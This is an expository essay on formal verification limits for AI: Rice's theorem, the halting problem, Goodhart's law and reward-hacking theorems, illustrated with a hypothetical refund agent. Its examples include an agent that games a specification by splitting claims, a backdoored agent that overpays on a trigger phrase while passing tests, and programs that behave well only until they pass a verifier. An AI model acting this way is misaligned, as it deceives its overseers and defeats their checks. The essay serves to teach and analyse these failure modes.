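# Formal verification of AI objectives and why every universal check is a proxy

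## Objectives, specifications and checkers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise requirement on every input. It is attractive for AI because a developer could write down what a system must never do, run a checker on the system, and get an answer that does not depend on which inputs were tested. But Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in computability theory, shows that no single procedure, however long it runs, can decide correctly for every program whether the program's behaviour meets a requirement, unless all programs meet it or none does. So a checker that returns a verdict on every program must either test something easier than the behaviour people care about, such as how the code looks, or get some programs wrong. Anyone who relies on such a checker is using a proxy, which is something people check or reward in place of what they want because it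 is easier to measure.

Proxies often work well enough until a person or a training process optimises against them. Working out how far that worry carries over from a theorem about all programs to one actual AI system is harder than proving the theorem.

### The refund agent

Suppose a retailer has an AI coding assistant write a refund agent, a program that reads customers' claims and issues payments. The retailer's only rule is that the agent must never pay more than $100 on one claim. A checker must accept or reject the program before it goes live. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a very similar situation, in which a gatekeeper decides from the code alone which programs written by an AI assistant may run.

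The retailer's objective, the thing it actually wants, is to settle honest claims without losing money to mistakes and fraud. Its specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do, one that divides all programs into those that meet it and those that do not. Write Paid(p, c, t) for the total that program p has paid on claim c after t steps of running. Then the specification is:

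for every claim c and every number of steps t, Paid(p, c, t) ≤ 100.

Finally, the check is the test that somebody carries out. The retailer might run the program on 10,000 old claims and accept it if no total exceeds $100.

There can be a gap between the objective and the specification, or between the specification and the check. Suppose the agent receives a $900 claim, files it as nine claims of $100 each, and pays all nine. It has followed the rule exactly, but the retailer has still lost $900. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) call behaviour that exploits this gap between objective and specification "specification gaming". Now suppose the agent caps every refund except on claims containing the phrase "blue teapot", where it pays $5,000. If none of the 10,000 old claims contains that phrase, the agent passes the check but violates the specification. This failure comes from the gap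 between specification and check, not from the wording of the rule.

Computer scientists have long separated these problems. Edsger Dijkstra called the step from an informal problem to a formal specification "the Pleasantness Problem", as the blogger egdaylight recounts, and treated the later step from specification to program as a different and more serious matter. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, similarly says that people must first know what they want from intelligent machines, then say it precisely enough for a machine to interpret, and then make sure that the machines act accordingly. Machine learning practitioners today often specify what they want only roughly. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning* gives the example of training a model to predict the next word of a text as a stand-in for giving a sensible response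 to any prompt. This works surprisingly well but is far from perfect.

The impossibility theorem takes a perfectly worded specification as given and concerns only the gap between that specification and the check. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), for instance, acknowledges that stating the actual objective is usually harder, but proves its result for a judge function that is already given. Rewording the refund rule would not remove the limit that such a proof establishes, and a flawless checker, if one existed, would not have stopped the agent that split the $900 claim.

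### Which properties, which programs

A trained neural network is a program, made up of a long list of numbers and some code that computes with them. Fox explicitly assumes that AI systems are programs and defends the assumption from physics: an AI system is a physical device, and as far as anyone knows, no physical device can compute anything that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could not.

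A program's behaviour is everything an outside observer could see it do, on every input. For the refund agent, that means the payments and messages it produces on each possible claim. A property is behavioural, or extensional, if any two programs with the same behaviour either both have it or both lack it, even if their code differs. The $100 rule is behavioural because two agents that make identical payments on every claim either both follow the rule or both break it. A text-dependent, or intensional, property can differ between two programs that behave identically. Examples are "has fewer than 500 lines" and "compares the amount with 100 just before every payment instruction", and a checker can check both by reading the code.

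Fox points out that some text-dependent properties, like the behavioural ones, cannot always be decided. One example is "begins with a comment line and never pays more than $100 on one claim". Deleting the comment can change whether a program has this property without changing its behaviour, so the property is text-dependent. But anyone who could always decide it could also decide the $100 rule alone, by first adding a comment line to the top of the program.

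The line between what a machine does and how it works also depends on what the observer sees. Pérez-Acle's observer has no clock, and Fox likewise treats running time as part of how a machine works, since two machines can give the same answers at very different speeds. He concludes that Rice's theorem alone does not settle requirements with a time limit, such as "answers every claim within a second".

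A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. The $100 rule is nontrivial because a program that never pays anything follows it, while one that pays $101 on every claim breaks it. This sense of "trivial" is narrower than the ordinary one. *Goedel Machines*, a paper on programs that rewrite themselves, points out that many machine-learning theorems concern properties that are trivial in this sense, although specialists consider the theorems far from trivial.

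A universal check covers every program in a language that can express any computation, as all the usual programming languages can if one ignores memory limits. The theorem rules out a single procedure that gets the answer right for every refund agent. Each individual agent still has a right answer, yes or no, and somebody may well find and prove it.

The specification above covers every claim and every number of steps, so it has infinitely many instances, although each one is easy to check by running the program on that claim for that many steps and adding up the payments. Computability theory has two terms for properties that a procedure can check. A property is decidable if one procedure always stops and correctly determines whether any given program has the property. It is confirmable ("recursively enumerable" in textbooks) if some procedure eventually outputs yes for every program that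 has the property and never outputs yes for one that lacks it, though it may run forever on programs that lack it.

Violations of the $100 rule are confirmable. A checker can list all possible claims, because each is a finite piece of text. It then runs the agent on the first claim for one step, on the first two claims for two steps each, on the first three for three steps each, and so on. If the agent overpays on claim number 40 at its 7,000th step, the checker will find the violation by round 7,000. If the agent never overpays, the search runs forever without reaching a verdict. Pérez-Acle compares such a procedure to a smoke alarm, because only its ringing is conclusive. If compliance were also confirmable, the rule would be decidable, because a checker could alternate between searching for violations and searching for compliance, and one search would have to finish. Pérez-Acle proves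 that compliance with a rule of this kind is not confirmable.

### The halting problem

These results rest on an older fact about the halting problem, which is the problem of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops on that input or runs forever. No procedure solves it for all programs and inputs. The proof is short, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the version that most textbooks now use.

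Suppose a procedure H always stops and correctly determines whether any program p halts on any input x. We could then write a program q that takes the text of a program p as input and calls H to check whether p halts on its own text. If H returns yes, q loops forever. If H returns no, q stops. Running q on its own text leads to a contradiction either way. If q halts, then H, being correct, returned yes, so q looped forever. If q does not halt, then H returned no, so q stopped. Every part of q apart from H is ordinary programming, so H cannot exist.

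Hamkins and Nenu find that Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which most people credit with the theorem, contains neither the halting problem nor the self-referential argument that it is undecidable, and that Turing's machines had no provision for stopping. Turing proved that closely related problems are undecidable, including one equivalent to halting. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is fair to give Turing qualified credit.

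Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it and waiting, but no general procedure can confirm that a program never halts. By the same alternation argument as before, running such a procedure alongside the program would solve the halting problem.

### Sound and complete checks

A check is sound if it never accepts a program that violates the specification, and complete if it never rejects one that meets it. *Soundness and completeness*, an essay on program analysis, compares the two kinds of error to those of a bank that screens card payments, which lets some frauds through and also blocks the card of a genuine customer who is somewhere exotic.

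Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone. A check that rejects every refund agent is sound, and one that accepts every agent is complete. A more useful sound check would accept only programs that send all payments through one standard routine, which keeps a running total for each claim and refuses to go over $100. This check is incomplete because it rejects agents that keep to the limit in other ways. A retailer might readily accept such false alarms, but only up to a point. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that false alarms can in practice be almost as bad as missed violations, even if theory suggests they are harmless. A check's error set is the set of programs on which it disagrees with the objective. Even a check that is both sound and complete for the $100 rule would accept programs like the claim-splitter, so its error set can include them.

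Papers define "sound" and "complete" differently, so each paper's definitions need checking. Pérez-Acle applies the words to a pair of rulebooks, one listing permitted programs and the other listing forbidden programs. The pair is sound if neither list contains a program that belongs on the other, and complete if every program appears on the list where it belongs. A checker that runs forever on some compliant agent may still be complete in the sense that it never rejects a compliant program, but in Pérez-Acle's sense the pair is incomplete because that agent is missing from the permitted list. In abstract interpretation, a technique that runs a program on rough descriptions of values such as "between 0 and 100", completeness implies freedom from false alarms. Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues say in *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* that completeness for all programs and inputs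 at once is very rare. Some builders of bug-finding tools reverse the terms because they treat an alarm as the positive result, so they call a tool "sound" if it reports only real bugs.

### Goodhart's law

An imperfect check does no harm if it is never applied to a program in its error set. Whether it is applied to one depends on where the programs come from, which is the subject of Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

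Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. The refund examples are hypothetical.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest score also picks luck, as when the best of 500 agents on a small test owes part of its lead to easy claims.
- Extremal: selection moves into a region where the old relationship fails. Low payouts may indicate careful assessment among ordinary agents, but the agent with the lowest payouts of all refuses everybody.
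- Causal: whoever is in charge acts on the measure and breaks its link to the goal, for example by removing the complaints form in order to reduce complaints.
- Adversarial: somebody with different goals exploits the measure, like a contractor who learns which claims are in the test and caps payments on those alone.

Manheim and Garrabrant regard regressional Goodhart as unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest kind to correct for, since a high score can be discounted in advance with ordinary statistics. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because it sets in suddenly.

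Selection pressure is how strongly a search favours candidates that score well on the check. One measure is the number of candidates from which the search takes the best. Suppose that 10,000 candidate refund agents pass the retailer's check, of which 9,999 keep the $100 rule and one is the blue-teapot program. The retailer ranks them by customer satisfaction, and the blue-teapot program comes top because the customers who received $5,000 are so pleased. With the same check and the same error set, a retailer who draws ten candidates at random and keeps the best has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the bad program, while a retailer who ranks all 10,000 is certain to choose it.

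More selection does not always make things worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does damage. So Rice's theorem shows that errors exist, but it takes further argument to establish whether a search finds them and how much harm they do. Theorems on reward hacking address those questions.

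### What kinds of evidence can establish

A worst-case proof covers every program or every input. A negative proof guarantees that any check of a certain kind fails somewhere, but leaves open whether the failure ever matters. Pérez-Acle says explicitly that his theorems neither show that deployed agents fail nor give a probability of harm. A positive proof, such as one that a particular refund agent never exceeds $100, is the strongest assurance available about the program, but it covers only the program as the mathematics describes it. It would not rule out a payment processor that sends every transfer twice.

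Real computers are finite, and running times have limits, so many questions about them are decidable in principle. Complexity results address how much computation the answers require. Pérez-Acle shows that if programs may run for at most T steps, any checker that is always right must take essentially T steps on some program. This result applies to guarantees covering all programs, but we can infer little from it about the retailer's agent, which may be simple enough to verify in a minute.

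Statistical and average-case results estimate how often an agent fails, but they don't prove that it never does. If an agent overpaid on one claim in 1,000, then 3,000 independent claims drawn from the usual stream would all be clean less than 5% of the time, so 3,000 clean results are decent evidence that the rate is lower than that. This inference applies only to claims drawn from the usual stream, and a customer who has heard that the agent overpays for the blue teapot can file that claim deliberately.

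It is hard to know how far experiments generalise. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the obstruction seldom arises by chance but does appear when somebody builds a program to provoke it. The reassuring result for random programs may therefore not apply to an AI assistant under pressure to pass a check, since the programs it writes are not random. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which measured what happens when a search strongly optimises a learned score, gives a similar warning about its own curves. The models of the time were too weak to manipulate the score deliberately, and the pattern might not hold once models could.

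Records of use show what people do when they have to apply a theory under a deadline. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto by researchers in program analysis, describes unsoundness as ubiquitous among practical tools that analyse whole programs and claim to be both precise and scalable. No proof or laboratory study would have shown this. But a record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, and it depends on who was using the system, so two years of records from ordinary customers are weak evidence of how the system will handle a customer who is looking for a claim it will overpay.

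## The proof that no check works for every program

Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem by a short construction that works directly on the refund agent. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026), a preprint on governing autonomous software, lists staying within a refund limit among the properties the theorem covers.

### A refund agent that solves a puzzle first

Take any program M and any input w for it. Write a refund agent that does the following whenever a claim arrives:

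1. Run M on w, without paying anything or sending any message.
2. If that run stops, pay $200 on the claim.

Call this agent R(M, w). If M halts on w, the agent reaches step 2 and pays $200, which breaks the $100 rule. If M never halts on w, the agent stays in step 1 forever on every claim and never pays a cent, so it keeps the rule. In short:

R(M, w) keeps the $100 rule exactly when M never halts on w.

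Suppose the retailer had a checker that always stops and correctly determines whether any given refund agent keeps the rule. Anyone could use it to solve the halting problem. Given M and w, they would write out R(M, w) and submit it. If the checker accepts, M never halts on w, and if it rejects, M halts. Since no procedure solves the halting problem, the checker cannot exist.

Writing R(M, w) requires no understanding of M, only pasting the texts of M and w into a fixed template. The run in step 1 must also be silent, so if M contains payment instructions, the agent simulates them without moving money. Pérez-Acle assumes that the programming language allows both, and notes that this is true of any language that can express any computation and has an interpreter.

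His version of the program solves a puzzle and then opens a safe. One of his puzzles is Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A refund agent could search 4, 6, 8 and so on for an exception and pay $200 if it finds one. It would keep the $100 rule if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle tested the safe-opening version with limits from 10 to a million steps, and it passed every test. A sensible retailer would still reject such a refund agent, but would be judging how the program is written, since nobody knows whether it would ever overpay.

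### The general proof

The refund construction works for any behavioural property P that some programs have and others lack. The proof has two cases and uses the silent program, which runs forever on every input and never outputs anything.

Suppose the silent program has P, as it does when P is the property of never paying more than $100. Let B be a program that lacks P, and let N be a program that silently runs M on w and then behaves like B. If M never halts on w, N behaves like the silent program and so has P. If M halts on w, N behaves like B and so lacks P. A checker for P would therefore reveal whether M halts on w.

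Suppose instead that the silent program lacks P, as it does when P is the property of eventually answering every claim. Given some program G that has P, we can build a program that silently runs M on w and then behaves like G. This program has P exactly when M halts on w, so a checker for P would again solve the halting problem.

The programs B and G exist because P is nontrivial. The proof also needs P to be behavioural, because the new program matches B, G or the silent program only in behaviour, not in text. The observer must have no clock, because M may run for a century before the new program starts to behave like B. Pérez-Acle also shows that no procedure can even confirm membership on the side of P that contains the silent program.

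*Rice's Theorem*, from the Open Logic Project's textbook, states the result in terms of functions. A partial computable function is one that some program computes, though the program may run forever on some inputs. Let C be any set of these functions. If a single procedure can decide which programs compute a function in C, then C is either empty or contains every partial computable function. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) states this in a heading, "Decidable extensional predicates are constant".

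In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies the theorem to AI by letting P be an "alignment property", and concludes that evaluating any nontrivial alignment property of a sufficiently expressive AGI is undecidable. For one fixed program, though, the question is decidable, because either a procedure that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer. The difficulty is knowing which. The paper's formal definition of a verifier, which must handle an arbitrary program, therefore matches the theorem better than the conclusion, which sounds like a limit on checking one particular system.

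### Four conditions that cannot hold together

Rice's theorem shows that at least one of these conditions must fail:

- The property is nontrivial.
- The property is behavioural.
- The check always stops and is always correct.
- The check covers every program.

Any three of them can be true at once. The retailer could give up the last one by making the coding assistant write agents in a restricted language, and much practical verification works this way. If the check has to cover every program, the retailer must give up one of the other three.

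Dropping the nontriviality condition makes a correct checker easy to build, but the retailer learns nothing from it. For example, the retailer might require that at least one other program issues exactly the same payments as the agent. Every program meets this requirement, because adding a comment line produces another program with the same behaviour. A checker that accepts every program is therefore always correct.

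Giving up the behavioural condition means checking the program's text. Consider two agents that each pay once per claim and then close it. Agent A computes half the claimed amount, compares the result with 100, replaces it with 100 if it is larger, and pays. Agent B pays half the claimed amount if the claim is under $200, and $100 otherwise. Both agents make the same payments and never exceed $100. Suppose a check accepts a program if a comparison of the payment with 100 stands just before every payment instruction. It accepts agent A but rejects agent B, which never compares the payment with 100. It also accepts a third agent that compares 60 with 100, pays $60, and then repeats both steps on the same claim, for a total of $120. The retailer could improve the check by also looking for a running total, but it would still depend on the text and disagree with the $100 rule on some programs.

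The remaining option is to leave the $100 rule unchanged and accept a check that sometimes runs forever or sometimes gives a wrong answer. The round-by-round search for violations never finishes on an agent that obeys the rule. The retailer can always get an answer by running the agent on the 10,000 old claims for a million steps each and accepting it if no total has exceeded $100 by then, but this test gives the wrong answer for the blue-teapot agent.

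By Rice's theorem, a timed test like this must depend on a program's text and not only on its behaviour, because the test always stops, covers every program, and accepts some programs but not others. Suppose one program pays $200 on every claim immediately, and another counts to ten million first and then pays $200. Apart from the delay, both make the same payments, yet the test rejects the fast program and accepts the slow one. *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem* makes the same distinction in a footnote. Whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 is decidable, and this is consistent with Rice's theorem because the question concerns the machine's steps and not what the program computes.

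### What an always-stopping check accepts

Suppose a check covers every program and always stops, and let A be the set of programs it accepts. A is decidable, since running the check decides membership in it. By Rice's theorem, A is either trivial or text-dependent. The retailer's objective is neither if it concerns only what the agent does and some programs meet it while others don't. So A differs from the objective, and the check's error set contains at least one program.

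This argument applies to any check that is a computation and always ends in a verdict, whether it is a test suite, a reward model (a neural network trained to score outputs) or a second AI system that reads the code. An objective that depends only on behaviour differs from A even if nobody has managed to put that objective into words.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that a gate that consults a human reviewer is not a computable procedure, so impossibility theorems about automated gates do not constrain it. They are right about what the theorems assume, but this gives no reason to think that people would do better. Fox assumes that no physical device can compute more than an ordinary computer can. If that assumption extends to brains, a fixed procedure carried out by people is under the same limit.

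### A program that runs the check on itself

The proof from the halting problem shows that every check fails somewhere, but it doesn't directly say where. A different proof constructs a program that a given check gets wrong. Let V be the retailer's check, which always stops and either accepts or rejects. Write a refund agent q that does the following on every claim:

1. Obtain q's own text.
2. Run V on that text.
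3. If V accepts, pay $200. If V rejects, pay nothing.

Because V always stops, q always reaches step 3. If V accepts q, q pays $200 on every claim and breaks the rule. If V rejects q, q never pays and so keeps the rule. V is wrong about q in both cases. If V could run forever, and did so on q, then q would be stuck in step 2 and pay nothing. It would keep the rule, but V would never accept it.

Kleene's recursion theorem shows that q can use its own text in step 1, even though that text has to be available to q before anyone has finished writing it. For any mechanical procedure f that turns one program text into another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). To get q, let f(p) be the program "run V on the text p, then pay $200 if V accepts and nothing if V rejects". The theorem then gives a program q that behaves as if it had run V on its own text.

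The proof is short. For any program text x, let d(x) be the text of a program that, on input y, does two things:

1. It runs x with the text of x as input, and treats the output as a new program.
2. It runs that new program on y.

Filling in a template produces d(x) from x, so some program v computes f(d(x)) from x. Let e = d(v). By the definition of d, e first runs v on the text of v, which gives f(d(v)) = f(e). It then runs f(e) on its input, so e behaves exactly like f(e).

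*On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (Kavvos, 2017) calls a program's access to its own code "intensional recursion" and gives a computer virus as one example. The technique works in everyday programming languages. *Kleene, Rogers and Rice Theorems Revisited in C and in Bash* (2007) carries out the constructions as C functions and shell scripts. On a typical server, a refund agent could open its own source file and run the test suite on it.

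Moser and colleagues use the same idea to study AI systems that propose changes to themselves. An automated gate V(p, q) decides whether to replace the current agent p with a candidate q. They define a score J(p), which is 1 if p halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and is 0 otherwise. The gate should accept q exactly when J(q) > J(p), and their Theorem 1 proves that no gate that always stops is both sound and complete. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. By the recursion theorem, there is a candidate q that runs V(p, q) and outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Accepting q is a mistake because q then scores 0, the same as p, and rejecting q is also a mistake because q then scores 1.

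The proof works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one achievable behaviour scores higher than another. It isn't enough for the scores to differ. For example, if each score consists of accuracy and speed, and every faster agent is less accurate, no agent may count as better than any other. A gate that rejects every change would then be sound and complete. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that for a gate of this kind, their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their theorem adds a specific candidate that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it. They also provide a version of the proof for Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

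Building q requires the gate's code or at least a way to call it. Moser and colleagues argue that hiding the gate changes only who can build the bad candidate, which exists whether or not anyone can find it. Hiding the gate may still be worthwhile, because a bad candidate that nobody can produce does no harm. But they warn that this protection weakens as the proposer sees which candidates pass and learns to predict the verdicts. If the proposer builds q from an imperfect prediction instead of the gate itself, the proof no longer guarantees an error, though one may well occur. A gate that stores past submissions still fails on some candidate in each state its memory can reach, and they show that adding randomness with bounded error doesn't help either.

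The construction also produces large programs. Unless q can call the check remotely, it has to contain a copy of the check, which makes it slightly longer than the check itself. Pérez-Acle proves a related result: any sound rulebook of n bits omits a compliant program of about n bits. If the check is a 100-gigabyte neural network, the self-referential refund agent would also take up about 100 gigabytes, which the retailer would probably notice. But a check can also fail on much smaller programs. The blue-teapot agent gets past a test on old claims with one extra line of code.

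### How many errors there are, and where

A retailer could add a special case to the check for each error it discovers, but this would never fix them all, because V errs on infinitely many programs. Suppose V erred on only finitely many, and the longest had L lines. We could then decide whether any refund agent p keeps the $100 rule by adding L + 1 comment lines to p and running V on the result. V would be right about the padded agent, which is longer than any program V gets wrong, and its answer would also hold for p, because comments don't change behaviour. But no procedure can decide the $100 rule for every agent. The programs V gets wrong may still be rare, just as powers of ten are rare among the whole numbers even though there are infinitely many of them.

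Self-reference also shows that if V is sound, it wrongly rejects at least one program for every compliant behaviour. Take the retailer's best refund agent, and write a program that runs V on its own text, pays $200 if V accepts, and otherwise behaves exactly like that agent. Accepting this program would make it a violator, so V rejects it, and the program then behaves exactly like the best agent. The same argument works for any other compliant behaviour. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, prove more generally that a sound verifier that always stops must reject at least one program with each possible behaviour. They conclude that a rejection alone gives no certain information about what a program does.

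If V is complete instead, the retailer is worse off. A program can run V on its own text, then pay $1 million on every claim if V accepts and nothing if V rejects. If V rejected this program, the program would pay nothing and so be compliant, but a complete check never rejects a compliant agent. So V accepts the program, which then pays $1 million on every claim. The same construction works for any bad behaviour, however extreme, so a complete check always accepts some program that behaves that way.

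Baldan and colleagues also prove that no decidable set contains every program with one behaviour and no program with some other behaviour. A check that stops on every program therefore can't limit its errors to borderline cases. Suppose the retailer only requires the check to accept every agent that never pays anything and reject every agent that pays $1 million on every claim, and allows any verdict on the rest. No check that stops on every program can meet even this requirement. The agents that a check misjudges may be strangely written, but their behaviour can be far from borderline.

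### Properties that include running time

So far, a program that pays at once and one that pays after a century have counted as behaving identically. A retailer may also care about speed, but Asperti (2008), in *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, shows that in an important range of cases a property remains undecidable even when it includes running time. Asperti studies sets of programs called complexity cliques. If a clique contains a program, it also contains every other program that has the same input-output behaviour and whose running time grows at the same rate as inputs get longer, ignoring constant factors. Asperti proves, under weak assumptions, that a decidable clique contains either every program or none.

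So no procedure can decide for every program whether it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Asperti shows that this property isn't even confirmable. The construction with M and w suggests why undecidability extends to running time. Running M on w takes the same time whatever the claim is. If M halts, a program that runs M on w and then behaves like B therefore takes only a fixed amount of time longer than B, and its running time grows at the same rate.

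Baldan and colleagues extend this approach to other facts about how programs work, including relations that hold between variables at a given point in the code. In one of their examples, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts a list of n items in time proportional to n log n.

Fox left open whether Rice's theorem settles a requirement with a fixed deadline, such as "answers every claim within a second". On a machine of known speed, this requirement is decidable for programs that read each claim one character at a time. If a second allows T steps, the program can read at most the first T characters before the deadline, so a checker only needs to try every possible beginning of that length. There are finitely many of these, though far too many to try in practice. Asperti's theorem doesn't apply because the running times of two programs in the same clique may differ by a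 constant factor, so one may meet the deadline while the other misses it.

### Robots and services that never finish

A deployed refund agent is probably a service that handles claims all day, and it may have to respond to every message within a fixed time. If so, it can't stop responding while it runs M to the end. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, point out that Rice's theorem therefore doesn't automatically apply to robots, and they prove a version that does.

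Their robot repeats a cycle in which it reads signals from its sensors, computes for a bounded time and outputs an action, which may be to idle. Its behaviour is the set of all the endless streams of inputs and actions that it can generate. A property specifies which streams are acceptable, and a robot has the property if all its streams are acceptable. The theorem covers properties that Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call regular, which meet two conditions:

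- If a stream is unacceptable, putting a finite period of idling before it doesn't make it acceptable.
- If a stream of nothing but idling is unacceptable, putting a finite period of any activity before it doesn't make it acceptable.

The $100 rule is regular, because an overpayment after an hour of idling is still an overpayment, and endless idling never breaks the rule.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen prove that no procedure can decide a nontrivial regular property for every robot. In their proof, a robot simulates the machine M a few steps per cycle, so that it always responds on time. If idling is acceptable, the robot idles while M runs, and if M halts, it starts behaving like a robot that violates the property. If idling is unacceptable, the robot behaves like one that satisfies the property while M runs, and if M halts, it idles forever. In both cases, the robot violates the property exactly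 when M halts. The second case reverses the outcome in Rice's theorem, because a robot can keep behaving well while it simulates M.

Regularity excludes some nontrivial behavioural properties that a checker can decide. One is "pays nothing in the first ten cycles", which a checker can decide by simulating ten cycles on every possible sequence of inputs, of which there are finitely many. The property isn't regular, because ten cycles of idling before an early payment would make the stream acceptable. It also depends on counting cycles, and Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties that depend on timing. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say it is easy to see that being ethical and being legal are regular. That seems too hasty for duties that a robot has to discharge only once, such as registering with an authority. Endless idling violates such a duty, but a period of activity that includes registering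 would repair the violation.

Their second theorem concerns verifiers that read the robot's program and also interact with it for a finite time before answering yes or no. The robot can follow the verifier's progress, so it can comply until the verdict arrives, then start to violate the property if the answer is yes and keep complying if it is no. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that no such verifier, algorithmic or not, can always be right. They require that a verifier that answers no would have done so whichever test it had chosen, and they admit that this requirement is strong. The proof also relies on the robot receiving the verdict. A retailer could keep test results away from the refund agent, but if the agent can tell real claims from test claims, the arrival of real claims will reveal that it has passed.

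Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that their results rule out "ethical governors", components meant to stop a robot from acting unethically while it runs. This does not follow for rules like the $100 limit, because the standard payment routine, with its running total, enforces the limit on any program that uses it without working out whether that program would have exceeded it. The theorems do count against a governor that must judge in advance whether everything a robot will ever do is acceptable.

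## Proofs about optimising against an imperfect check

Rice's theorem guarantees that the retailer's check has an error set, but a program in that set does no damage until somebody deploys it. A Goodhart failure therefore rests on two separate premises:

- The existence premise: the check and the objective disagree about at least one program.
- The search premise: the process that proposes and selects programs tends to arrive at one of these.

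Rice's theorem shows only that the error set has members, not that optimisation will select one of them. In the earlier ranking of 10,000 refund agents, the blue-teapot agent came top on customer satisfaction. If it had made its overpayments six weeks late, it would still have been in the error set, but customers might have rated it last, and then the retailer would not have chosen it.

Most theorems about the search premise come from reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, and its value is the average total reward it collects. Developers can rarely write down the true reward, a score for what they want, so they train on a proxy reward. This proxy is the check, and it gives a score rather than a verdict. It errs when it ranks two policies in the wrong order.

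### Hackable pairs of reward functions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the values of policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and no change of policy that raises one value can lower the other. The definition permits ties, so an unhackable proxy may assign the same value to policies that differ in true value.

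Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any gain on the proxy is at least 1 point and neglecting the kitchen loses at most 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner values those two twice as much. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are instead worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that counts the number of clean rooms is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2.5 points) above cleaning the kitchen alone (3 points).

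### Why randomness makes almost every proxy hackable

The cleaning robot has only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Far fewer proxies survive once an agent may also act at random. Suppose a refund agent can handle each claim in three ways, and the retailer's proxy simply counts investigations:

| Action | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate, then pay what is due up to $100 | 10 | 10 |
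| Pay a flat $50 | 6 | 0 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

If the agent must treat every claim the same way, the proxy never reverses the true ranking, though it gives the flat $50 payment and a refusal the same value. But an agent that investigates half the claims at random and refuses the rest has a true value of 5 and a proxy value of 5. The proxy ranks it above an agent that always pays $50, which has a true value of 6 and a proxy value of 0, so the true value and the proxy form a hackable pair.

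The retailer might try to fix this by giving the flat payment a proxy reward of x instead of 0, but this works only if x = 6, which makes the proxy the same as the true reward. If x = 5.9, an agent that investigates 59.5% of claims and refuses the rest has a value of 5.95 under both functions, so the proxy ranks it above the flat payment although it is slightly worse. If x = 6.1, an agent that investigates 60.5% of claims and refuses the rest has a value of 6.05 under both functions, so the proxy ranks it below the flat payment although it is slightly better.

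Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there, with later actions counting less. We can treat a policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, and its value changes linearly as the point moves. All policies with the same true value lie on one flat surface, and all policies with the same proxy value lie on another. If two such surfaces cross at some policy, there is a wedge between them where the proxy is higher and the true reward lower than at the crossing. An agent that can vary its behaviour slightly in every direction can reach that wedge. The wedge is absent only if the two functions rank all policies identically, so that the surfaces coincide, or if one function gives every policy the same value.

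So over all policies, including random ones, a pair is unhackable only if the two functions are equivalent in this sense or one of them is trivial. (The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case.) The same holds for only the policies whose proxy score is within some small distance of the best, or only those that are nearly deterministic. The theorem therefore still applies when a competent search ignores bad policies.

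### Finite sets of policies

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 2 gives a different result for finite sets of policies. If at least two policies in the set differ in how often they take some action, every true reward has a nontrivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids trivial functions. Each policy's value changes continuously, so two policies must tie before their order can reverse, and the reward function at the first tie is the required proxy. In the refund example, we could lower the reward for a flat payment from 6 towards −1. At 0 it ties with refusing, which gives the proxy in the table. Below 0, the proxy would rank refusing above paying, and the true reward and proxy would form a hackable pair even without randomness.

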